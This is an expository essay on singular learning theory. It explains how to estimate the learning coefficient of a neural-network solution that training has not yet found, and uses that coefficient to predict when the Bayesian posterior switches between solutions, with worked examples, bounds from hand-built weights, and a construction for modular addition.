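# Estimating the learning coefficient of solutions a network has not yet found

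## The learning coefficient and what it is used to predict

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the set of acceptable parameter settings for a model shrinks as the required accuracy increases. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe introduced it as part of singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, whose parameters can change without changing the output. In a textbook model such as linear regression, λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network it is at most that and usually much lower, and it depends on both the task and how the network solves it. Two solutions to the same problem can therefore have different λ. These two values and the accuracy of each solution can be used to estimate roughly how many training examples a Bayesian learner needs before it switches from one solution to the other.

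### A network as a statistical model

A network with d weights can be treated as a statistical model that assigns a probability p(y | x, w) to every possible answer y, given an input x and weights w. The loss of w is the average of −log p(y | x, w), where the logarithm is natural, so the loss is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Averaging over the n training examples gives the training loss Lₙ(w), and averaging over the distribution that generates the data gives the population loss L(w). Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, already has this form. Squared error also has it if the network's output is treated as the mean of a normal distribution.

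A Bayesian learner does not search for a single best w. It starts with a prior, a density φ(w) over all weight settings, and after n examples it holds a posterior density proportional to

exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w).

Weight settings that fit the examples badly lose their share of the posterior exponentially fast in n. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, calls a model regular when a single weight setting minimises L and the loss curves upward from it in every direction. As data accumulate, the posterior of a regular model tightens into a bell curve around that setting. Networks fail both conditions. Swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, and so does changing the incoming weights of a unit whose outgoing weight is zero. The best settings then form curves and surfaces, some of which cross, and a bell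 curve cannot describe a posterior that spreads along them.

### The volume law

Take a weight setting w* at a local minimum of the population loss, a small neighbourhood around it, and a tolerance ε. Write V(ε) for the volume of the settings in that neighbourhood whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ by the way this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero:

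V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number, the multiplicity, which is 1 in the simplest cases and otherwise adds a slowly growing logarithmic factor. The exponent for one neighbourhood is the local learning coefficient at w*. The same law applied to the whole parameter space gives the global learning coefficient, which equals the smallest local coefficient at the best settings, as Furman and Lau (2024) note in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. The local coefficient is the one to use for questions about a particular solution, meaning a way of doing the task together with the weight settings that implement it in a given network.

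In a regular model the excess loss near w* is, in suitable coordinates, a sum of d squares. The settings within ε of the minimum form a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. If a network has ten weights but its excess loss is a sum of only eight squares, two weights can vary without changing the loss. The volume is then proportional to ε⁴, and λ is 4, not the 5 that counting all the weights would give. Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* uses this example. When the equally good settings form a smooth surface, λ is half the number of directions that change the loss.

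Where lines of best settings cross, counting weights or directions of curvature can give the wrong learning coefficient. The smallest case has two weights, a and b, and outputs abx for an input x. Let the correct output be zero for every x. The excess loss is then proportional to a²b², which is zero along both axes, so the best settings form a cross. If a and b each range from −1 to 1, the share of that square in which a²b² is below ε is √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The learning coefficient is the exponent of ε, ½, and the logarithm makes the multiplicity 2. Half the number of weights would give 1 instead of ½, and half the number of directions in which the loss curves upward at the centre of the cross would give 0, because the loss is flat there to second order. At ε = 0.0001, a²b² is below ε in about 5.6% of the square, while the regular loss a² + b² is below ε in less than 0.01% of it. Reducing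 ε a further hundredfold divides the share by about seven for a²b² and by a hundred for a² + b².

Watanabe's general recipe for λ uses products of the same kind. When the excess loss is a product of even powers of separate coordinates, such as u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂), and the prior is flat in those coordinates, each coordinate that appears contributes 1/(2k). The smallest contribution is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that share it. For a²b², both weights contribute ½. For w₁²w₂⁴, an example in Lau and colleagues, the contributions are ½ and ¼, so λ = ¼. A theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that such coordinates exist for any analytic loss, meaning one that a power series describes near each point. Changing to these coordinates distorts volumes, so the recipe has to correct for that. Finding the coordinates is hard. In 2024 Furman and Lau could cite exact values for a few families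 of model, but for no deep network with nonlinear units.

### Free energy and the competition between solutions

The posterior mass of a region of weights, before normalising, is the integral of exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) over the region. Its free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of that mass, so a region with low free energy has high posterior probability. The volume law gives the size of Fₙ almost at once. With n examples, a setting whose loss exceeds the best in the region by 1/n has its density cut by a factor of e, and settings much worse than that hardly count. The mass is therefore roughly exp(−n Lₙ(w*)) times V(1/n), and the law puts V(1/n) at c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Minus the logarithm of the product is

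Fₙ ≈ n Lₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a constant.

That is a sketch. Watanabe states the theorem with its conditions on the loss, the prior and the noise in the data. People usually keep only the first two terms, n times the loss plus λ log n.

Now take two solutions in the same network: S, which is simple and less accurate, and A, which is complex and more accurate. Let ΔL be the loss of S minus the loss of A, and Δλ the coefficient of A minus the coefficient of S, so that both are positive. In the form that *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gives to the comparison, the log-odds in favour of A are

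n ΔL − Δλ log n,

up to terms that grow more slowly. Every further example adds about ΔL nats of evidence for A, however many came before it. The charge for A's complexity goes up by a fixed amount, Δλ bits, each time the data double, because twice the data means half the tolerance, and at half the tolerance the volume around a solution falls by a factor of 2^λ. While n is small, doublings come quickly. Going from 100 examples to 200 brings in only a hundred examples' worth of evidence, and S keeps most of the posterior even though it fits worse, because so many more settings around it fit tolerably well. Once n is large, a single doubling brings in tens of thousands of examples, and the evidence they carry swamps the charge.

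The crossover sample size is the n at which the two free energies are equal. If one ignores the slower terms, it solves

n / log n = Δλ / ΔL.

For n above e the left side only rises, so there is at most one crossover in that range. If A had both the lower λ and the lower loss, there would be no crossover, and A would hold more of the posterior throughout. If the two losses are equal, the posterior increasingly favours the solution with the lower λ as n grows. *Patterning* (2026) builds on this equal-loss case, where λ determines which algorithm the posterior favours, and tries to influence which one that is.

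### A worked crossover

Suppose S has λ = 20, A has λ = 60, and A's loss is 0.01 nats per example lower. Then n / log n = 40 / 0.01 = 4,000, and solving numerically gives n of about 42,600.

| Examples n | Evidence for A from its lower loss (nats) | Charge for A's higher λ (nats) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 276 | S by 266 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 332 | S by 292 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | S by 268 |
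| 42,600 | 426 | 426 | even |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | A by 539 |

A lead of 268 nats means odds of e^268 to one, so at 10,000 examples practically all of the posterior is on S. The later shift to A is abrupt. Near 42,600 examples, each new example changes the log-odds by about 0.009 nats, so odds of 100 to 1 for S become 100 to 1 for A within roughly 1,000 examples, a little over 2% of the sample. Watanabe describes the posterior as jumping from one neighbourhood to another, and lists these jumps among the things that make it hard to tell whether learning is going wrong.

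S's lead over A in the posterior peaks at 4,000 examples. In the Bayesian setting, the expected error on a new example is about the loss of the solution plus λ/n. Measured relative to A's loss, this is 0.01 + 20/4,000 = 0.015 for S at n = 4,000, and 60/4,000 = 0.015 for A. With more data, a learner confined to A would do better on new examples, yet the posterior stays on S for about another 38,000 examples. The coefficient is thus used to predict both when A overtakes S in expected error and when it does so in the posterior, and here the two sample sizes differ by a factor of ten. Watanabe makes the general point that the region with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest generalisation error.

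The formula is exact only in the limit of large n, and nobody understands the discarded terms well, so its accuracy at finite n has to be tested empirically. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested it on a network small enough for them to sample its posterior. The network compresses six input features into two hidden units and tries to reconstruct them. Its weights assign each feature a vector in the plane, and in the relevant solutions the tips of the vectors form regular polygons. The pentagon, which leaves one feature out, has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874. The hexagon has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. The hexagon also needs larger weights, which the prior disfavours by 2.75 nats. Including that term, Chen and colleagues calculated that the posterior would switch from favouring the pentagon to favouring the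 hexagon at 601 examples. In their samples, the switch happened between 600 and 700.

This is a very close match, in a case where theory supplied the exact λ of both solutions. The constant can matter a lot, since without the prior term the same equation gives about 445 examples, a quarter too few. It matters less at larger scales. In the example of S and A, a constant of 2.75 nats would move the crossover by about 300 examples in 42,600.

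The calculation does not describe training as engineers practise it, where gradient descent runs for a long time on a fixed set of examples. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, use λ to rank solutions by their share of the posterior, while the optimiser's dynamics determine when, if ever, training moves between them. In the polygon network, Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior does make that transition.

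### When no network has the solution yet

The worked example took the 60 as given. Murfet starts from the same assumption when he explains the coefficient's use to Filan. He says that someone who knows two qualitatively different solutions, and can estimate or derive λ for each, can say which one the posterior will favour. But a forecast of the crossover is most useful before it happens, while every trained network still implements S. At that stage A is an undiscovered solution, which the network could represent but no training run has reached. Its loss is often easy to guess, because a solution that does the task perfectly has the lowest loss the data allow. Its λ is unknown, and the crossover moves slightly more than in proportion to Δλ.

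The standard estimator samples weights around a trained solution w* with noisy gradient steps and turns the average rise in loss into an estimate of λ, so it can't be used before w* has been found. *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that even when w* is available, the estimate mostly reflects something other than the geometry of a singularity. Measuring V(ε) for smaller and smaller ε and reading off the exponent isn't feasible either, and *Singular learning theory exercises*, a problem set on the forum LessWrong, calls it completely intractable in practice.

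λ can still be bounded or estimated indirectly. One can write down weights for A by hand, count how many directions away from them change the function, and in favourable cases take half that count as an upper bound on λ. If the hand-built weights sit at a crossing, like the centre of the cross in the ab model, algebra may tighten this bound. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives such bounds, without any training, for networks with one hidden layer at weights that reproduce the target function exactly. The length of a program that does the task can also give an upper bound. A more experimental approach is to shrink the task until training finds the solution, or to start the sampler from the hand-built weights, and then to measure λ at several small sizes and extrapolate to the size of interest.

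## Deciding exactly what is to be estimated

Bounding or extrapolating λ for an undiscovered solution only makes sense after specifying which λ is meant. The volume V(ε) depends on the network, data distribution, loss and prior, and changing any of them can change the exponent λ. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) defines λ for the triple of model, true distribution and prior.

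### Network, data and prior

Suppose the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A normal model with variance 1 whose only weight is its mean is regular, with λ = ½. A mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1 has three weights, which are the share α of the first component and the two means μ₁ and μ₂. For this model, *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) gives λ = ¾. Both models can reproduce the true distribution exactly, so λ differs only because their weights encode it differently. In a network, the encoding depends on the depth, the width, the activation function and any rule that ties or freezes weights.

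The choice of input distribution matters as much. In a linear regression on images, the weight on a pixel that is always blank has no effect on the output, so it adds 0 to λ instead of ½. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) reports several such pixels in its set of handwritten digits. For a forecast, the right distribution is the one that the future training run will draw from, including its rare inputs.

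The prior matters mainly through its support, the set of weight settings to which it gives any probability. Raising or lowering the density around a solution changes only the constant term in the free energy, but excluding settings can change λ. For example, if the prior on the mixture restricts μ₁ to between 1 and 2, the model can still match the data by setting α and μ₂ to zero, but λ rises from ¾ to 1.

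### One weight setting or the whole solution

The mixture also shows why it matters whether the target is one weight setting or all the settings that implement a solution. When both means are zero and α is, for example, 0.4, the local learning coefficient is ¾. The model computes the same distribution when α = 0, μ₂ = 0 and μ₁ = 1, but the coefficient there is 1, because small changes to α or μ₂ alter the output while changing μ₁ alone does not.

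As with the global coefficient, a forecast about a solution needs the lowest local coefficient among all the weight settings that implement it. Someone who writes down weights by hand picks one of those settings, seldom knowing whether it has the lowest coefficient. The coefficient there, even if computed exactly, is an upper bound on the solution's coefficient. The forecaster must also say which settings count. Two different algorithms can compute the same function in one network. A forecast of when a capability appears should count the settings for both, while a forecast of which algorithm appears needs a separate estimate for each.

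### Skalse's criticism and Murfet's reply

Since λ depends on the encoding, a low λ need not mean a simple function. Skalse (2023) based *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* on this point, arguing that a learner's generalisation depends on its prior and on its parameter-function map, the rule that turns weights into a function, and that the theory abstracts away from both.

Skalse's example is a learner with 15 weights that fits polynomials of degree four. The constant term is one weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a product of five. The loss is smooth and the learner has more weights than it needs, so the theory applies. He supposed a single training example, with input 1 and output 1, which the functions 1, x, x² and x⁴ all fit. He claimed that the solution with the lowest λ is a complicated one, because more directions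 in weight space leave it unchanged. If so, the learner would favour complicated functions over simple ones and generalise badly from few examples.

Daniel Murfet, the mathematician Filan interviewed, replied in the comments that he was not sure which function had the lower λ in this example. His doubt was justified. If the loss covers only the one training example, the constant term enters linearly, so the weight settings with zero loss form a smooth surface of dimension 14 and λ = ½ whichever polynomial the weights encode. If the inputs take five or more values and the true function is one of these polynomials, the excess loss behaves like a sum of five squares, one for each coefficient. The squares involve separate weights, so their learning coefficients add. Each is ½ whether or not the true coefficient is zero, so λ is 5/2 for both the constant and x⁴. The two differ only in multiplicity,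 which is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴ if the prior allows weights of zero. The higher multiplicity gives the constant a slight advantage.

Although the example fails, a smaller learner still supports the general claim. It has two weights, a and b, which encode the line a + (1 + b³)x. Near a = b = 0 the learner computes x, and the excess loss behaves like a² + b⁶, so λ = ½ + ⅙ = ⅔. To compute the zero function it needs a = 0 and b = −1, where the loss is approximately quadratic in both weights and λ = 1. With the usual encoding, a + bx, both functions have λ = 1. Murfet accepted from the start that somebody could build such a learner.

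His main reply was that λ measures how hard it is to represent a distribution with the weights of a given model, not the complexity of the distribution itself, such as the length of the shortest program that generates it. He also separated two questions about generalisation. The first is how a model with far too many weights can generalise at all, which he thinks the theory comes close to explaining. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, and he wrote that the results are far from answering it. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. He also agreed that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in real networks, and that the theory might help to explain sudden changes during training.

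Skalse's argument means that a forecaster can't assume an undiscovered solution has a low λ because it looks elegant on paper, or reuse a value from a different architecture. In the same thread he called it a type error to say that a function has a low λ, since the value depends on the learning machine. Murfet's reply defends the use of λ that matters for forecasting, which is comparing two solutions within one network. That comparison requires their coefficients in that network but no theory of which functions are simple. Jesse Hoogland, another researcher in the thread, added that transitions depend on relative loss and relative complexity. An encoding that added the same amount to every coefficient would not move the crossover.

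### Solutions that are not at a minimum

The local learning coefficient is defined at a local minimum of the loss, and a solution written down in advance may not have one. The most common case is cross-entropy with deterministic labels, where every input has exactly one correct answer. Once a classifier gets every example right, it can always lower its loss by scaling up its outputs. *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) proves for linear classifiers that the weights then grow without limit, and that the loss goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough. *Theory IIIb* (2018) extends the divergence result to deep multiclass networks.

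A classifier with one weight s shows what this does to λ. Let s be the log-odds that it gives to the correct label on every example, so that the loss is log(1 + e^(−s)). To bring the loss below a small ε, s must exceed about log(1/ε). What happens next depends on a choice that people often leave unstated:

| Choice | Where the minimum is | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prior on s, no limit | nowhere finite | infinite: the volume shrinks faster than any power of ε |
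| Flat prior on s from 0 to 10 | at the edge, s = 10 | 1 |
| 1% of labels flipped at random | s = 4.6 | ½ |

The value of 1 exceeds half the parameter count, which is the upper limit for minima in the interior of the prior's support. Flipping some labels gives the cleanest definition, but the minimum moves outwards when few are flipped, reaching s = 9.2 if one label in 10,000 is wrong. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) proves a similar result for data that a linear classifier can almost separate. With few flips, the exponent of ½ holds only at tolerances well below the error rate of the labels.

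A hand-built solution may also be slightly inaccurate, for example when a few hidden units approximate a multiplication. If some nearby parameter settings have lower loss, they count towards V(ε) however small ε becomes. V(ε) then levels off at a positive value as ε shrinks, so its exponent is zero and the solution appears to have no complexity.

One remedy is to run gradient descent from the hand-built weights to a nearby minimum and check that the network still works in the same way. Another is to measure distance from the hand-built network's outputs instead of from the correct answers. Scherlis and Belrose do this for trained networks with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence is zero at the starting weights, so they are always a minimum. The result measures how precisely the weights must be set to reproduce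 the hand-built network's approximation, and the forecaster has to count the approximation's errors separately, as part of the loss.

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, give a reason to worry less about small errors. They split the patterns in a sequence distribution into large and small ones and prove that dropping the small ones barely changes the sampling estimate of λ if they barely affect the model's gradients and probabilities. The estimate then describes a coarser version of the data, for which the weights may be close enough to a minimum. For language models, Chen and Murfet support the assumption that small patterns have little effect partly with plausibility arguments.

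### The exponent and the volume at a real tolerance

The learning coefficient λ is defined in the limit as ε goes to zero, but a training set of n examples can only distinguish differences in loss of about 1/n. The exponent that describes how the volume of weights with excess loss below ε shrinks can change between those two scales. Take one weight w between −1 and 1, with excess loss 0.01w² + w⁴. The squared term dominates very close to zero, and λ = ½. The fourth-power term dominates further out, and the volume shrinks as if λ were ¼.

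| Tolerance ε | Comparable n | Share of settings within ε | Exponent at that tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 31% | 0.26 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 16% | 0.29 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 7.9% | 0.36 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 3.0% | 0.46 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 0.50 |

At 10,000 examples, λ log n is 4.6 nats, but with a flat prior the weight actually contributes 2.7 nats to the free energy. With a thousand such weights, the formula would be off by about 1,900 nats. A loss difference of 0.01 per example takes 190,000 examples to add up to that much, so a prediction of the crossover could be far off even if λ were known exactly.

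Real networks probably contain many directions like this one. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a forum post, argues that exact singularities are fragile, since a slight mismatch between the idealised loss and the real one removes them. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee that the asymptotic formula holds grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights. The post's clearest example is a weight matrix factored into two smaller ones. The singular values of such matrices, which measure the strength of their components, tend to fall off gradually. Treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong free energy, and even the wrong rate at which it grows. The post concedes that worst cases often don't occur.

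Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself, at a stated tolerance. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate that a random draw from the initialisation distribution has a one in 10 to the power 360 million chance of being within 0.01 nats of the trained network. The negative log of that probability is roughly 830 million nats. Even if λ had its largest possible value, about 15.5 million, λ log(1/ε) would be about 71 million, less than a tenth of the 830 million. Their method tends to underestimate volumes, so the true negative log probability may be lower. Much of it may also be shared by any two solutions in the same network, and would then cancel when they are compared.

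A forecast of the crossover therefore needs the volumes of both solutions at a tolerance of about 1/n, for n near the expected crossover. In the notation of the worked crossover, the posterior moves from S to A when

n ΔL ≈ log V_S(1/n) − log V_A(1/n).

Replacing the right-hand side with Δλ log n is safe if both volumes already follow their power laws and the constants nearly cancel, as they did to within a few nats in the polygon network. Murfet pointed out to Skalse that the size of a region enters the free energy only through the constant term, while λ measures how quickly the volume shrinks as an almost-right solution is refined. This is correct for large n, but at a fixed n the constant may be larger than the λ log n term.

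Sampling estimates already measure at a finite tolerance. The sampler multiplies the loss by nβ, where β is the inverse temperature, so it spreads as widely as a posterior after nβ examples. Chen and Murfet call β a resolution dial, and in recent experiments on Pythia-6.9B, a larger model of the same family, they used nβ = 10. If a forecast concerns 40,000 examples, a value measured at nβ = 10 describes a much coarser scale.

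A finite dataset causes a further difficulty when the task itself is finite. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible input pairs. The free-energy formula assumes independent draws from all of them, with repeats, but experimenters usually train on a fixed subset. A solution that memorises 4,000 pairs then differs from one that memorises 3,000, so the memorising solution has no single λ to put into the formula. Which solution gradient descent finds is a separate problem. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks mathematicians which algorithm training selects among those that fit the data.

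### What an estimate should state

- The network, including its width, activation function and any tied or frozen weights, and the prior with its limits.
- The distribution of inputs, the loss, and the rate of label noise if there is any.
- Whether the value belongs to one weight setting or to the best setting of the solution, and which settings count as the solution.
- Whether the weights are at a minimum and, if they are not, what the excess loss is measured from.
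- The tolerance or sample size at which the value holds, or that it is the limit for small ε.
- Whether it is exact, an upper bound or a measurement.

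## Writing the solution down by hand and counting its parameters

The simplest way to bound the λ of an undiscovered solution is to build it by hand, count its constrained weights, and halve the count. A weight is constrained if it must stay close to its value for the network to keep doing the task.

### Why a construction bounds λ

Start from a realising parameter, meaning a weight setting that reproduces the target function exactly. Suppose that d* of its weights are constrained and the rest can range over a box of fixed volume B. More precisely, suppose there is a constant C such that, for every small ε, the excess loss stays below Cε as long as each constrained weight is within √ε of its hand-built value and the free weights are anywhere in the box. Each constrained weight then has an interval of length 2√ε to move in, so these settings fill a volume of

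B · (2√ε)^d* = B · 2^d* · ε^(d*/2).

All of them have excess loss below Cε, so V(Cε) is at least this large. Replacing ε by ε/C changes only the constant, so V(ε) is at least some positive constant times ε^(d*/2).

By the volume law, V(ε) is about c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1) for small ε. If λ were larger than d*/2, V(ε) would fall below any constant multiple of ε^(d*/2) as ε → 0, because a positive power of ε shrinks faster than the logarithmic factor grows. That contradicts the lower bound on the volume, so λ ≤ d*/2.

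The constrained weights can move by √ε because, near a realising parameter, the excess loss behaves like the square of the output error. If the inputs are bounded, moving the weights by √ε changes the output by at most a constant times √ε, so the excess loss is at most a constant times ε. The argument doesn't require a smooth activation function, so it also covers ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero for negative ones. The prior density must stay above some positive number throughout the region.

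The proof uses only one region of low loss. If somebody later finds a simpler implementation, with fewer constrained weights, its region will have a larger volume at small ε and the bound will drop. If the λ of the current solution S is right and the constant terms are negligible, an upper bound on the λ of the undiscovered solution A gives an upper bound on the crossover sample size. In the earlier example, someone whose hand-built version of A had 160 constrained weights would estimate its λ as 80 instead of 60 and predict a crossover at about 66,600 examples instead of 42,600.

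### Six tanh units and a target that needs two

Consider a network with one input, one output, six hidden units and no biases. It computes

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x) + … + a₆ tanh(b₆x),

so it has 12 weights. The inputs lie between −1 and 1, the output has normal noise with variance 1, and the prior is flat on weights between −5 and 5. Let the target be tanh(x) + tanh(3x). This needs two hidden units, so the other four are redundant. It is a small case of the model that *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* analyses.

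Counting all 12 weights gives the bound λ ≤ 12/2 = 6. We get a better bound by giving the first two units the target's weights (a₁ = 1, b₁ = 1, a₂ = 1, b₂ = 3) and setting the output weights of the redundant units, a₃ to a₆, to zero. The input weights of those units, b₃ to b₆, can then take any value without changing the output. Eight weights are constrained and four are free, so λ ≤ 8/2 = 4.

To find the constants in the proof, suppose the eight constrained weights move by at most √ε. Each needed unit then changes the output by at most 2√ε and each redundant unit by at most √ε, for a total of at most 8√ε. The excess loss is half the mean squared change, so it is at most 32ε. If the four free weights range from −1 to 1, the region has volume 2⁸ε⁴ · 2⁴ = 4,096ε⁴. Replacing ε with ε/32 gives V(ε) ≥ ε⁴/256.

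A redundant unit is also harmless if its input weight is zero, whatever its output weight, or if it has the same input weight as the first needed unit and their output weights add up to 1. Each option again constrains one weight per redundant unit, so the count is still 8. These families of solutions cross, for example where both weights of a redundant unit are zero, and analysing the crossings lowers the bound below 4.

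### The counting procedure

1. Write down weights that do the task, using as few units as possible.
2. Check the function on every input if the task is finite, and otherwise prove that the excess loss is zero.
3. Find the continuous symmetries, which are ways of changing the weights gradually without changing the output, and subtract one from the count for each independent one.
4. Embed the result in the full network, choosing for each redundant unit and layer the arrangement that constrains the fewest weights.
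5. Count the constrained weights and halve the total.

The symmetries depend on the activation function. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so each needed ReLU unit has one free direction. This direction is curved, but a smooth change of coordinates straightens it and changes volumes only by a bounded factor. A tanh unit has no such direction. Flipping the signs of its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged, but this gives a separate copy of the solution, and a finite number of copies affects only the constant c.

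A weight that has to be zero still counts, because it is as constrained as one that has to be 3. A construction with few non-zero weights therefore doesn't necessarily have a low count. Weights that share one value by design count once only if the full network also ties them together, since otherwise training can move each one separately.

Software can do much of the counting. It differentiates the output with respect to each weight, treats each derivative as a function of the input, and finds how many of these functions are linearly independent. This number, the rank, is 8 in the example when b₃ to b₆ are distinct and non-zero. The rank gives a valid count only if it stays the same at nearby solutions. At the crossing where the redundant units' input weights are also zero, it falls to 4. Half of that, 2, is a lower bound on λ, so the local coefficient at the crossing lies between 2 and 4.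 If a program checked only the crossing and reported 2 as an upper bound, that bound could be too low.

### Deep ReLU networks

For ReLU networks, the cost of redundant units can disappear. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, assume that a ReLU network with N* layers generates the data, with normal noise on its output. The learner has at least as many layers, and at least as many units in each corresponding layer. Any extra layers must be at least as wide as the last hidden layer of the generating network. If the inputs are bounded or never negative, the expected free energy is at most nS + λ_ReLU log n plus a constant, where S is the entropy of the noise and

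λ_ReLU = ½ Σ H*ₖ(H*ₖ₋₁ + 1), summed over k from 2 to N*.

H*ₖ is the width of layer k of the generating network, and layer 1 is the input. The formula gives half the number of weights and biases in that network. The learner's width and depth don't appear in it.

Their proof is the volume argument with the tolerance set to 1/n. They hold the needed weights within 1/√n of their target values and let the others vary over ranges that don't shrink with n. Redundant units get negative incoming weights and a negative bias, which keeps their output at zero, so their outgoing weights are also free. Extra layers get weight matrices close to the identity, with small positive entries added. Signals between layers are never negative, so these units stay on the linear part of the ReLU. The extra layers together act as one invertible matrix, which the last layer can undo. The last layer's weights are already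 constrained, so the extra depth adds no constrained parameters.

When inputs are unbounded and can be negative, a negative bias can't keep the first hidden layer's redundant units at zero for every input. Their outgoing weights have to be close to zero instead, which adds ½H*₃(H₂ − H*₂) to the bound, where H₂ is the width of the learner's first hidden layer.

In a ReLU version of the running example, with biases and a target that needs two hidden units, the generating network has 7 parameters and a learner with six hidden units has 19. For bounded inputs, the theorem's bound is 3.5, while counting every parameter gives 9.5. For unbounded inputs, the theorem's bound is 5.5. Adding two more layers of six units gives the learner 103 parameters, but the bound for bounded inputs remains 3.5. The theorem doesn't account for the scaling symmetry of the two needed units. Accounting for it leaves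 5 constrained parameters and lowers the bound to 2.5.

The theorem assumes that the network can represent the target exactly, but Nagayasu and Watanabe note that the same inequality holds if the best achievable excess loss is much smaller than 1/n. So the bound can still be used for a hand-built solution with a small fixed excess loss, as long as the sample size n is well below one over that excess loss.

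### Convolutional networks and skip connections

The trick with the extra layers requires each layer to be able to apply any linear map, which a convolutional layer can't do because it applies the same small filters at every position of an image. To pass a signal through unchanged, the centre of each 3×3 filter must have one particular value and the other eight entries must be zero, and a later layer can't undo an arbitrary change to them. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) also proved bounds for this case in *Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection*, which covers ReLU networks with 3×3 filters, average pooling, fully connected layers and a softmax output. They assume that the inputs are bounded and that the learner contains the network that generates the data.

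Without skip connections, their bound is half the parameter count of the generating network plus ½(9H + 1)H for every extra convolutional layer, where H is the number of filters in the generating network's last convolutional layer. A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. With skip connections and a learner that meets the same conditions, the extra term vanishes, so the bound doesn't grow with depth. In a block with two or more layers, this is because negative weights can shut off the path through the block while the skip connection carries the signal past it.

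The experiment used two classes of 4×4 images, with weights drawn from the posterior by noisy gradient steps. The generating network has 26 parameters. If the sampler works, n times the average test error should approach λ.

| Learner | Upper bound on λ | Half of all parameters | n × test error (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra layer | 13 | 25 | 16.0 (1.9) |
| One extra layer, no skip connections | 32 | 99 | 10.0 (0.9) |
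| Two extra layers, no skip connections | 51 | 173 | 58.4 (2.3) |
| One extra layer, skip connections | 13 | 99 | 11.4 (2.3) |
| Two extra layers, skip connections | 13 | 173 | 15.6 (1.2) |

The errors with skip connections hardly grow with depth, as the theorem suggests. But three of the five measurements are above the upper bound, and the second is lower than the first although its network is larger. Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute that drop to the sampler needing longer runs in large networks. The experiment shows that half the parameter count is far too high for deep networks, but it is too noisy to test the formula closely.

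### Hand-built weights for modular addition

The best-known hand-built weights are for modular addition, the task of returning the remainder of a + b after division by p. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives an explicit formula for the weights of a network with one hidden layer whose units square their input. Each number enters as a list of p entries, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so each hidden unit has p weights for each number and p output weights, 3p in all.

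Each unit has a frequency k and three phases. Its weights are cos(2πka/p + φ₁) for the first number, cos(2πkb/p + φ₂) for the second and cos(2πkq/p + φ₃) for each possible answer q. Squaring the sum of the first two cosines produces, among other terms, cos(2πk(a + b)/p + φ₁ + φ₂). If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, multiplying this term by the output weight produces ½cos(2πk(a + b − q)/p), which has no phase. The sum of these terms over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies peaks sharply at the correct answer. The other terms still depend on the phases. Gromov draws the phases at random, so they cancel only approximately, and the network becomes more accurate as it gets wider.

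Gromov's trained networks arrived at nearly the same weights as his formula, with φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ concentrated around zero, so the formula probably describes a solution that training can reach. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports a similar match for sums of four numbers modulo 11. Weights can be harder to write down than to learn. Gromov's networks learned modular multiplication, but he couldn't find a formula for the weights.

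Random phases leave a small error, so counting the parameters requires an exact version of the solution. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem that, among networks of this type with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, those with the widest margin between the right answer and the wrong ones have weights of exactly this form and use every frequency. With 4(p − 1) units, there are eight for each frequency, which is enough to cancel the unwanted terms exactly.

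Six units are also enough. For t from 0 to 5, let φ₁ be 60t degrees and φ₂ be 240t degrees. The angles in each unwanted term are then equally spaced, so the term sums to zero over the six units. Under squared error, the network needs one more unit, with constant weights, to remove a small offset and match targets of exactly 0 and 1.

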